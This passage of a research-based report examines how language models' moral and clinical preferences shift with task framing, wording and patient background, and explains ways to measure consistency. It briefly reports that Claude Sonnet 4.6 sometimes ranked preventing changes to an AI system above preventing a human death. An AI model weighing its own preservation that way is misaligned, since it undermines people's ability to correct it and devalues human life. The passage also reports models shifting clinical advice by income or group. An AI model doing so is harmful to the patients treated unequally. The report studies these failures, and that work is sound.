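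Φ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability, and equal utilities give 50%. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's utility by another's to get an exchange rate. If averting a death scores 3 and receiving $1 million scores 1.5, averting the death counts for twice as much as the money. If averting a death still scores 3 in another context but the money scores 0.75, it counts for four times as much, so the exchange rate has doubled.

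For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This comparison exaggerates the shift, because random variation between five estimates would be enough to push the ratio above 1. The average shift from one context to another was smaller, at 1.55-fold. Ratios are also unstable when the second outcome's utility is close to zero, because a tiny change in it can double the ratio. This probably explains the most extreme figures, such as shifts of more than 150-fold in 5% of Mistral's pairs. When the researchers compared saving a life with receiving $1 million or $100 million, the highest rate was typically about 1.9 times the lowest, which is still a large difference in how a model values a life.

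### Whether a model has one set of values

These results challenge an influential claim by Mazeika and colleagues that large language models develop coherent values of their own. According to Trhlik and colleagues, that study had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and fitted the same kind of utilities to their choices. The utilities described the choices well, especially those of larger models. They also stayed consistent when the researchers translated the questions into seven languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or put unrelated text before the questions. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a model has stable priorities and stable exchange rates between outcomes.

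Much of each model's ranking of the 50 outcomes stayed stable when Trhlik and colleagues changed the task. The correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. Models generally ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. World events, such as nuclear war, moved least.

Rankings can change in ways that matter even when their correlation is 0.96. With 50 outcomes, the correlation would be about 0.96 even if every outcome moved four places. The actual average move was 2.5 places, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For example, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other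 three contexts.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's choices are coherent and remain so when the form of the question changes. Trhlik and colleagues found that the utilities change when the task changes. A model could have coherent utilities within each context that differ from one context to another, so Trhlik and colleagues' results leave the claim of coherence largely intact. But they are strong evidence against treating a single set of exchange rates as a fixed property of a model.

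The shift could also occur without any change in the model's values. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it predicts a Reddit user would choose, much as a lawyer argues differently for an insurer and for a claimant. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants. Although the person affected receives the same decision either way, the distinction would matter more to an engineer trying to fix the problem, since clearer instructions might correct a mistaken inference about the user.

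The neutral context, a bare question, also gave unusual results. Models hedged most in their reasoning there, and their subjective rankings favoured richer countries more than their five-context average did. Researchers often use bare questions to measure what a model "really" prefers. These results suggest that a bare question is just another context, and that its answers may be less representative of typical use than answers from a realistic task.

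### Everyday disputes told in different ways

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict.

The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to edit the posts. Small edits removed a sentence or changed a detail such as the weather. Changes of viewpoint either replaced the forum's language with a plain first-person account or retold the story in the third person. On a smaller sample, they left the posts unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict. They required the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system prompt (the text an operator uses to set a model's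 general behaviour), or removed the instructions. The table shows how often verdicts changed.

| Model | Disagreement on identical text | Small edits | Change of viewpoint | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
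| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits mostly cause no more change than repetition does. This is slightly too generous to the models. The first column counts disputes on which three runs did not all agree, while the small-edits column compares one new run with the usual verdict. If a model has a 3% chance of giving an unusual verdict on each run, three runs will disagree about 9% of the time, but one new run will differ from the usual verdict only about 3% of the time. On that basis, small edits probably did change some of GPT-4.1's and Claude's verdicts.

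Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect, altering 24.3% of verdicts on average. The third-person version changed 27.3%. The plain first-person version changed 21.3%, even though it could differ from the original by little more than asking "Am I at fault?" in place of the forum's usual phrase. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that a new viewpoint can subtly alter how responsible or deliberate someone seems, which may be morally relevant. They also describe prompts tailored to each format, so the instructions may account for part of the effect.

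Lawyers and doctors routinely make similar changes of viewpoint when they summarise a client's email or turn a patient's message into a clinical note. If these changes affect legal and medical decisions as they affected everyday disputes, a model might judge the summary or note differently from the original, even if it contains every material fact.

Other edits added a line that could count as evidence, such as the narrator's friends taking a side. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first said that no one was at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models switched to blaming him. The new ending gives his opinion of himself but no new facts about what he did, so the change of verdict is hard to justify.

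The largest changes came when the researchers removed the instructions and the models just responded to the post. The share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the responses gave no verdict. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice instead. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a dispute may conclude that they are in the right, while the same model would blame them if a mediator asked it for a verdict.

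The exact size of this effect is uncertain. Another model converted the free responses into verdicts, and two human annotators doing the same task agreed on only 66% of a sample that deliberately included many ambiguous responses. They agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the narrator was to blame.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also argue that the way of asking matters more than anything in the story. Their samples do not allow such a direct comparison. They chose the smaller sample so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore contained more of the disputes on which any change was likely to alter the verdict. The experiment does establish that moving or reordering instructions can change a verdict. Reasoning models were not immune either.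 On the smaller sample, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and two others changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

### The patient's income and background

Details about the person can also affect which principle a model applies, even when the task stays the same. For *Socio-Demographic Modifiers Shape Large Language Models' Ethical Decisions*, Sorin, Korfiatis and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 clinical dilemmas, each with a yes-or-no choice between two ethical principles. They gave the dilemmas to nine openly available models, with and without descriptions of the patient's social background (53 in all), and repeated every combination ten times. The total was 492,480 prompts, according to the abstract as reproduced in a blog post on Stephen's Lighthouse (2025).

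All nine models changed some of their choices. When the prompt described a patient as having a high income, they more often chose the utilitarian option and less often put the patient's own good or avoiding harm first. When it described the patient as belonging to a marginalised group, they gave more weight to autonomy. A model like this would be more willing to respect Ruth's wish to go home if her file said she belonged to such a group. That could be welcome respect for her choice, but it could also mean sending her home when the doctor would otherwise have tried harder to persuade her to stay.

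The largest shifts were in utilitarian choices, and none of the models was consistent across all the dilemmas. With half a million answers, even a trivial shift would be statistically significant, so significance does not show that the effect was large. Some descriptions may also have been relevant in some dilemmas. Ruth's income, for instance, could determine whether she can pay for a nurse at home. Sorin and colleagues say that the shifts were not clinically justified, which seems right in general but may not hold in every case.

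Another large experiment looked at ordinary clinical recommendations instead of ethical dilemmas. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's background but not the clinical information. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients, and mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also directed Black and homeless patients towards urgent care or invasive procedures more often.

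The ChatGPT Health test found no significant effect of race, but it was too small to rule out a large effect and examined a different system, so both findings could be correct.

### From these experiments to courts and clinics

Three different failures could follow from a model whose preferences shift. Each would affect Ruth in a different way.

| Failure | What might happen in Ruth's case |
|---|---|
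| Unequal treatment within one deployment | The hospital's tool supports Ruth's wish to go home, but advises admission for a wealthier woman with the same illness and the same wish. |
| Disagreement between deployments | The hospital's tool supports going home, but a different tool at her family doctor's surgery, built on the same model, advises admission. |
| A test that does not carry over | The hospital tested the model with bare questions and found that it respected patients' choices, but in the discharge tool it puts safety first. |

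The direct evidence of unequal treatment within one deployment comes from Sorin and colleagues and from Omar and colleagues, who changed the patient's background within a fixed task. It covers clinical decisions but not legal ones. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* provides no such direct evidence. The hospital's tool handles every patient's file with the same task and instructions, so a context that favours safety would favour it for all patients. In the everyday disputes, people with the same conflict can get different verdicts because they describe it differently. None of this shows that a model would treat litigants unequally, and in the one appeal that Posner and Saran simulated, a sympathetic defendant made no difference to GPT-4o's decisions.

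Trhlik and colleagues observed that the same model made different choices when deployed in different tasks. But they did not test legal or medical tasks, where prompts usually include statutes, precedents or guidelines that narrow the possible answers. In their experiments, shifts were generally smaller when the question had a firmer factual basis. The effect might therefore be modest in a routine benefits claim and larger in a case like Ruth's, where the guidelines leave the weighing of factors to judgement.

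Some disagreement between deployments is legitimate. A tool that drafts arguments for a tenant should favour the tenant, but one that advises the judge should not. An insurer may ask whether a patient's policy covers a hospital stay, while her doctor asks whether she needs one. Disagreement is a fault when two tools give different answers to the same question about the same person under the same standard. This fault would be hard to notice, because a patient or litigant would seldom see both tools' advice.

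The experiments most directly support the third failure, in which values measured in one context can fail to hold in another. Trhlik and colleagues found many examples of this across all five models. They did not test legal or medical tasks, so the size of the problem in those fields is unknown, and nobody can assume that a result from a bare question will hold there. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise a similar concern in their survey of 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. They argue that existing tests focus mainly on matching human judgements in carefully selected scenarios, and may not assess the moral reasoning that real deployments require.

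A model that chooses consistently in a simple test can still make a basic error when the context changes. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Its preference was stable when they swapped the order of the options. They then added a deadline of between one and five years, which only the six-month payment could meet. The model chose the ten-year payment about half the time, mostly because of its position in the list. Several leading commercial models made the right choice at least 95% of the time, so this error is avoidable.

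Some newer models give nearly the same answer to a clinical dilemma on every run, but this doesn't predict what they would do in another task. A hospital could reasonably rely on a test without context to show that a model puts saving a life above saving money, since broad priorities like that stayed the same in every context tested. To learn how the model would weigh Ruth's wish to go home against her safety, the hospital would have to test it inside the discharge tool.

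## When a consistent model is still a problem

Suppose the hospital runs that test, and the discharge tool advises admitting Ruth every time, however the staff word her case. The advice could still be bad. Her pneumonia may be mild enough to treat at home, in which case the tool will make the same mistake with every patient like her. Or admission may be defensible, but the tool puts safety above patient choice for everyone, when good doctors disagree about which should come first. Or the tool may be applying a rule that patients over 80 with pneumonia stay in hospital, when Ruth's circumstances call for an exception.

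A tool that misses a good reason to make an exception in a case is not fully consistent, but it would pass any test that only repeats or rewords that case.

### Errors that repeat

Asking again does not protect a user from an error that the model makes every time. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the same asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, so a patient who asked twice would probably have received the same bad advice both times.

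A second opinion from another person is worth more. If two doctors each miss a condition in 10% of patients, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it in only 1%. If a model misses it in the same 10% of patients on every run, a second run catches none of them. (Real doctors fall somewhere in between, since they learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases hard.)

Stable errors are at least easier to find and fix. A hospital that discovers the asthma problem can correct it for every patient at once, but its tests may miss an error that appears in one run out of twenty.

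### One set of values for every patient

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePrism, a test of how models rank the four principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice). It consists of 50 clinical dilemmas and a method for inferring a model's values from its choices.

GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas from published cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 that remained. Each dilemma presents a choice between two medically reasonable recommendations, such as whether to hold a patient in a psychiatric emergency against their will, and rules out an obvious compromise. Twelve models, in the role of an experienced physician, each answered every dilemma ten times at a temperature of 1. Twenty-five physicians in the United States each answered every dilemma once.

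The models' answers hardly varied between runs. For eleven of the twelve models, all ten runs agreed on more than half of the cases (a median decision entropy of zero). The typical model gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on 82% of the cases. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options.

The physicians disagreed widely. Their median entropy was 0.855, equivalent to an 18-to-7 split. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.244. If the two options were about equally popular overall, two physicians would have agreed on roughly 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

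These two results don't show that a model is steadier than a doctor, because no physician answered a case twice. It is fairer to compare how much models differ from each other with how much physicians do, and Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference. The average distance between two models' values was 0.100, and between two physicians' values 0.114. The models on the market therefore have a range of values, but a patient using a hospital's tool is exposed only to those of the model the hospital has chosen.

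A model's consistency also does not show which questions are contested. Models varied no more on the cases that divided physicians than on the others (the average correlation was −0.005). Their written explanations were more informative, mentioning on average 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally. A patient who read the whole answer would often learn that there was something to be said for the other option, but a hospital that extracted only the recommendation would lose that warning.

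### How ValuePrism infers a model's values

ValuePrism labels each recommendation +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates the value and 0 if it has no effect on it. The labels for Ruth's case might look like this.

| Value | Send home | Admit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Beneficence | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Nonmaleficence | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Justice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method assumes that these differences, multiplied by a weight for each value, determine the odds of each choice:

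log( P(send home) ÷ P(admit) ) = the sum over the four values of weight × difference

A standard statistical procedure can find the weights that best reproduce a model's decisions across 50 cases with different trade-offs. One case is not enough, because many combinations of weights would produce the same choice. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for autonomy, 0.4 for beneficence, 0.3 for nonmaleficence and 0.2 for justice. The sum for Ruth is then 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, which gives a 55% chance of sending her home. If the weight on autonomy were 0.2 instead, the chance would fall to 35%.

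Chandak and colleagues convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%, using softmax, the formula that turns a language model's scores into word probabilities. They set its temperature at 0.262, the value that best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. The first set of weights becomes 50% autonomy, 23% beneficence, 16% nonmaleficence and 11% justice. Autonomy had only 40% of the total weight before the conversion, which magnifies differences, so the published shares are best read as a ranking that shows only roughly how far apart the principles are.

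The ranking depends on the labels, which are open to dispute. When eight physicians relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels. The new labels changed the top-ranked value for six of the twelve models. The order of the models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. ValuePrism is therefore better at finding a model with unusual values than at identifying a model's top value. It also assumes one set of weights for all 50 cases, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how priorities change with the clinical context.

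### Why most models fall within the physicians' range

The physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7%. To judge whether a model's values were unusual, the researchers measured how far its shares lay from the group's, and compared this with how far individual physicians lay from their colleagues. Eight models were no further away than 95% of the physicians were. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. (OpenAI helped to fund the study, so it is to the researchers' credit that one of its models is among the four.)

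A model can easily fall within this range because the physicians differ so much from one another. Some of that spread is probably measurement error. Each physician gave only 50 answers, and the priorities of 14 of the 25 could not be distinguished from equal weighting. Imprecise estimates vary more, which widens the range.

The result shows that most of these models have priorities that some doctor on the panel might share. But the panel was a volunteer sample, mostly from academic medical centres, and the comparison did not include patients' own priorities. Chandak and colleagues liken a typical model to an opinionated physician, and they worry about what happens when one such physician advises everyone. If 18 of 25 doctors would admit Ruth, she has a 28% chance of meeting one who would send her home. With a single model, her chance is close to either zero or 100%, and the same for every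 patient in her position.

### Who gets the kidney

When two patients need the same organ, only one can get it, so the values behind the choice matter even more. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 14 pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People had already judged the same pairs in an earlier experiment. They chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their responses, while the models did so in 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.31% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of theirs.

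The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in almost every scenario, but the models seldom did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

Some models also based every choice on a single factor. In a second experiment with 28 pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always preferred the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health, and the two DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient. Most people also put age first, but they made exceptions, such as when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. These choices were perfectly predictable because the models ignored facts that people considered relevant.

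Dickerson and colleagues tried to correct this by training smaller models on a sample of human decisions. The models then expressed indecision more often, but mostly about pairs that people had been able to decide. Matching how often people are undecided is therefore not enough, because a coin flip is useful only when the two claims are close.

Both experiments need human decisions as a reference, and the choice of humans affects how the models are judged. Isaac Kohane, one of the researchers behind ValuePrism, calls for a much larger reference in *The Human Values Project* (2025). He proposes an international effort to collect human decisions, starting with triage, where medicine already uses AI models. The project's main component, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record what lay people and professionals decide, and what they think they ought to decide, across many clinical situations.

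This would fill a gap, because 25 American physicians cannot represent the world's patients, but it would not settle which values a model should apply. If the data showed that most patients in one country want to be told a grim prognosis and most in another do not, a hospital would know that preferences differ, but it would still have to decide whether to follow the local majority or ask each patient.

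### Why these models look steadier than the legal ones

GPT-4o changed its answer at least once on 43% of the 500 split appeals, but only 3% of its kidney choices went against the majority. The temperature was zero for the appeals and 1 for the kidney choices, so random word choice would have made the kidney choices less consistent. The type of question is a more likely explanation. A kidney choice compares three facts about two patients and ends in a short answer, while each appeal required an analysis of arguments that the researchers had deliberately balanced. The models could also see their earlier kidney choices in the chat, which may have made them more consistent.

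ValuePrism's dilemmas are also deliberately balanced, and the models could answer them at any length. The newer models tested on them, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, still gave steady answers, which is some evidence that the generation of model matters too. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same models on both sets of questions.

Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers count. Suppose a model gives an unusual answer to a question on 5% of runs. The legal experiment called a question unstable if even one of 20 answers differed, so it would label this one unstable about 64% of the time. ValuePrism counts at least nine matching answers out of ten as near-perfect agreement, so it would report near-perfect agreement on the same question about 91% of the time.

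Chandak and colleagues tested how three models responded to several kinds of change to the ValuePrism cases. Rerunning the original text changed 3% of decisions, and rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9%, even when every word was different. Reversing the ethical meaning of those sentences changed 23%. The models were right to respond more to meaning than to wording, but more than three-quarters of their decisions stayed the same after the reversal. The flip rate alone can't show whether this was sound because other values still outweighed the altered one, or whether the models gave too little weight to what the patient wanted.

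ValuePrism's results are compatible with the evidence that models' preferences shift from one task to another, because the model always had the same task of playing a physician advising a patient.

### A judge that never departs from the law

Most of these clinical dilemmas have no correct answer. A legal question can have one, but a model that always finds it may still be open to criticism. *Silicon Formalism*, the sequel to Posner and Saran's simulated war crimes appeal, tested this by repeating with a model an experiment first run on real judges.

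In the original experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary car accident case. The main question was whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Some judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, which follows a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others sat in one in South Dakota, which follows a looser standard that the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute governs. Both parties lived in the same state, and Klerman and Spamann took the standard to require that state's law. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case.

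The table shows how often each decision-maker followed the law, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

A perfectly consistent decision-maker could score 50%, the same score expected from guessing. Anyone who applied the law of the place of the accident in every case would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota. A similar pattern may explain part of the judges' score. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), a later summary, reports that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to follow the older rule instead.

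The score also depends on what counts as an error. *Silicon Formalism* follows the original experiment in counting any departure from the law as an error, but adds that a departure may not be truly lawless. South Dakota's standard gives judges discretion, and a judge who reached the "wrong" result there may have been using it. The 52% is therefore not an accuracy rate in the usual sense, at least for the South Dakota half of the cases.

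The French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes a further complication. The two states' laws differ in content as well as form, since Wyoming's rule favours the place of the accident and South Dakota's standard favours the parties' home state. A judge who thought it fairer to apply the law of the place of the accident would seem to follow the law in Wyoming and depart from it in South Dakota. The experiment cannot distinguish that preference from a tendency to obey rules more than standards.

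### Whether the judges' departures were wise

According to Computertrends, *Silicon Formalism* renews the war crimes study's argument that judges' willingness to depart from strict rules can be a strength. The paper does not conclude that GPT-5 would make a better judge. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner asked whether anyone would want law students, who are similarly rigid, as judges. He suggested that models learn the "official story" of law from written opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. On this view, a model can reproduce judges' justifications without having learned how judges reach their decisions.

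There is little evidence that these judges departed from the law wisely. An early draft of the original paper, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (2021), found that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. They may have been showing mercy to an injured person or disregarding a limit the legislature had chosen. Following the old rule in South Dakota looks more like habit than discretion. In this experiment, unlike the war crimes appeal, the more sympathetic party did no better. The experiment also can't show that litigants were better off because judges departed from the law.

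Some writers would welcome a judge like GPT-5. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new nation that could appoint a "Judge.AI" and argues that textualists, who decide cases by the wording of the law, could not object. He argues that the whole purpose of textualism is predictability, and that the machine would be far more predictable than any court today. He considers the remaining objections moral ones, which he says are not a textualist's concern.

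He aims his argument at textualists, and someone who values fairness as well as predictability can reject its conclusion. The argument also depends on a predictable machine, which does not yet exist for every kind of case. GPT-5 was perfectly predictable on one choice-of-law problem that the researchers had designed to have a definite answer. If a model's decisions change with the format of the question, litigants can predict them only if they know exactly what the court will type.

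The contrast between rigid machines and flexible people may be exaggerated. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that a simple decision tree using a few facts can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions. Defendants in such a court are already subject to something close to a rule, but they can't read it. The paper also points out that people may still prefer human discretion because they consider it more legitimate, even if it is no more accurate.

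Models do not always apply rules literally. Suppose a café bans dogs to keep its floor clean, and a customer arrives with a guide dog in clean boots. Letting the dog in would break the rule as written but hardly affect its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments on cases where a rule's text and purpose can conflict, and finds that at least some models respond to both much as people do.

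When newer models err, they may tend to apply rules too rigidly, whereas weaker models tend to use unjustified discretion. *JusticeAxis*, a test published in October 2026, appears to divide decisions into balanced ones, rigid applications of a rule, and uses of discretion with no proper basis. GPT-5.6 scored 93.8% for balance, 5.5% for rigidity and 0.8% for ungrounded discretion. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 34.4%, 20.3% and 45.3%. GPT-5.6's errors were mostly rigid, but they were few, so rigidity is a much milder problem here than the choice-of-law result might suggest.

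### Arbitrary decisions at scale

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, argues that a single arbitrary decision by an algorithm usually does not wrong anyone. If one employer rejects a good applicant for an arbitrary reason, the applicant can try another. The moral problem arises when many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, because the same arbitrary reason can then shut a person out of a whole range of opportunities.

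In medicine, a shared model could leave more patients with no access to a treatment. If 100 patients with equally strong claims to a treatment apply to three clinics, and each clinic picks half of them independently and at random, about 12 or 13 will be refused by all three. If the clinics instead share a model that ranks the patients by some trivial difference in their files, the same 50 will be refused everywhere. The model is perfectly consistent and each clinic makes as many offers as before, but four times as many patients go without the treatment.

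Creel and Hellman suggest breaking up this uniformity, for example by adding randomness to the algorithm. The case for randomness is strongest when several people have equal claims to a scarce good that cannot be shared. A lottery gives each of them the same chance, so it treats like cases alike even though the outcomes differ. A model that always picks the younger of two nearly identical kidney patients gives the older one no chance, because of an age difference that may hardly matter.

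One objection to randomising is that it wastes information. If one patient needs a kidney much more urgently than another, a coin flip would be unjust, and a clinic that randomised all its decisions would lose whatever accuracy its model had. The argument for randomising therefore applies only to close cases, or to lotteries that give people with stronger claims better odds. Someone then has to decide which cases are close enough, which is a contestable value judgement.

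Randomness is also the wrong remedy when nothing is scarce. If the hospital has a free bed, Ruth gains nothing from a tool that imitates the doctors by recommending going home to a random 28% of patients. A tool would help her if it let her say how much being at home matters to her and took her answer into account. Chandak and colleagues raise the possibility of steering a model towards a patient's values in this way, but say that current evidence suggests models are hard to steer. They also consider showing clinicians the advice of several models with different values. That would reveal the disagreement, but someone would still have to resolve it, and choosing which models to include is also a value judgement.

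A model's instability is also no substitute for a lottery. A fair draw has known odds, happens once and leaves a record. GPT-4o found for Colorado in 12 of 20 runs, but nobody had chosen those odds, and a user who disliked the answer could have run the model again. A clinic that wanted a lottery would do better to use its model to identify the patients with equal claims, then hold the draw separately, where others could check it.

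Chance is less acceptable in courts than in clinics because a litigant is entitled to a decision with reasons. Judge Shull lost his job over a coin toss for this reason. Posner accepts that some cases are close enough to be decided either way, but he wants a person to be accountable for the result: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

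## How consistency is measured

A hospital that wants to know whether its discharge tool varies too much or too little has to test it on many cases, because running Ruth's file twice would reveal very little. The test also needs several versions of each case, and enough repeat runs to separate the effect of changing a case from the variation between identical runs.

### Building the test

The hospital should start with test cases like those the tool will handle, in roughly the same proportions. Suppose 90% of discharge decisions are routine, with a flip rate of 1%, and the other 10% are close calls, with a flip rate of 20%. The overall flip rate is 2.9%, but a test in which half the cases are close calls would give 10.5%. As long as the hospital reports the two groups separately, it still makes sense to include extra close calls, because most flips occur there.

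It should then list the changes it will make to each file and what each change ought to do to the decision.

| Change to Ruth's file | What the decision should do |
|---|---|
| A nurse rewrites the notes in a different style | Stay the same |
| The file gives her a different name | Stay the same |
| Her oxygen saturation falls from 95% to 86% | Stay the same or move towards admission |
| Her daughter, a nurse, offers to stay with her for a week | Stay the same or move towards going home |

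A material fact does not have to reverse every decision. If the tool already recommends admission, adding low oxygen to the case should not change that, and a switch to discharge would be a fault. The list also needs some patients for whom the new fact should reverse the decision. Otherwise, a tool that ignored oxygen levels could pass.

Clinicians should check every version before anyone sees the tool's answers. A rewrite can accidentally change a fact, such as by turning "can't keep water down" into "is drinking less", and a different decision may then be correct. At least two clinicians should read each pair of versions independently, and the hospital should rewrite or drop any pair on which they disagree. If the hospital also plans to compare the tool with doctors, it should not keep only the pairs on which doctors' own advice stayed the same, because that would make the doctors look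 more consistent than they are.

### Finding the run-to-run baseline

Next, the hospital runs the unchanged files several times. Suppose the tool recommends admission for Ruth in 90% of runs, however the nurse words the notes. If the hospital runs the original and reworded notes once each, the two recommendations will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A researcher who made only this comparison would report an 18% flip rate for a rewording that had no effect. Two runs on the original notes would also differ 18% of the time, so the hospital subtracts this baseline from the flip rate between wordings.

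The baseline has to use the same kind of comparison as the test, unlike the baseline in the experiment on everyday disputes. The hospital should also run the original and reworded files in random order. If it ran all the originals on Monday and all the rewordings on Tuesday, any change caused by an overnight model update would look like an effect of the rewording.

Running the tool once on each version of the notes can show that wording matters on average, but not which patients it affects. To find that out, the hospital has to run each version many times and compare the results. Suppose the tool recommends admission in 18 of 20 runs on Ruth's original notes and 9 of 20 on the reworded ones. If wording made no difference, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

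Repeat runs also show whether a system always fails on the same cases. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, recommends reporting the variation for each task as well as the average. A hospital using an AI tool can tell which patients to send to a doctor instead only if the tool fails on the same kinds of cases each time.

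### Entropy, kappa and pass^k

Stability and flip rate are enough for many purposes, but researchers also use three other measures. Decision entropy measures how spread out the repeated decisions on one case are:

entropy = − the sum over all decisions of (share of runs × log₂ of that share)

When 14 of 20 runs agree and the other six all give the same alternative answer, entropy is 0.88 bits. It is 0.29 bits for a 19–1 split and 1 bit for an even split. Entropy ranks cases in the same order as stability when there are only two possible decisions, but with three or more it also reflects how the minority answers are spread.

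Entropy doesn't measure how different the decisions are. A triage tool that splits evenly between seeing a doctor tomorrow and the day after has the same entropy, 1 bit, as one that splits evenly between resting at home and calling an ambulance. Entropy estimated from a small number of runs also tends to be too low. If a tool gives a minority answer 10% of the time, its true entropy is 0.47 bits, but five runs will all agree about 59% of the time, giving an estimate of zero.

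Chance-corrected agreement, usually called kappa (κ), allows for the fact that two sets of decisions will sometimes match by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the hospital runs its tool twice on 100 patients and the two runs agree on 92. If each run admits 50 patients, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.84. If each run admits 95, chance would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa is 0.16. Correcting for chance is useful because two runs of a tool that admits nearly everyone will match on most patients anyway. But the correction makes kappa depend on the mix of patients, so two hospitals with the same tool could get very different values. If both runs admit everyone, kappa is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero. Researchers should therefore report the raw agreement as well.

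The third measure, pass^k, is the chance that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. Yao and colleagues used it in their 2024 paper on τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk. If a system succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = (ways to choose k runs from the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k runs from all n)

With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 60%, because 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain two successes. The researcher then averages this figure over all tasks. A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The table compares two imaginary systems with the same accuracy.

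| | Always succeeds on 70% of tasks, always fails on the rest | Has a 70% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| pass@5 | 70% | 99.8% |
| pass^5 | 70% | 16.8% |

These systems have the same accuracy, and the unpredictable one scores higher on pass@5. Pass@5 can be a reasonable measure for a programmer who can test five drafts and keep the one that works, but a patient usually gets only one answer and can't check it.

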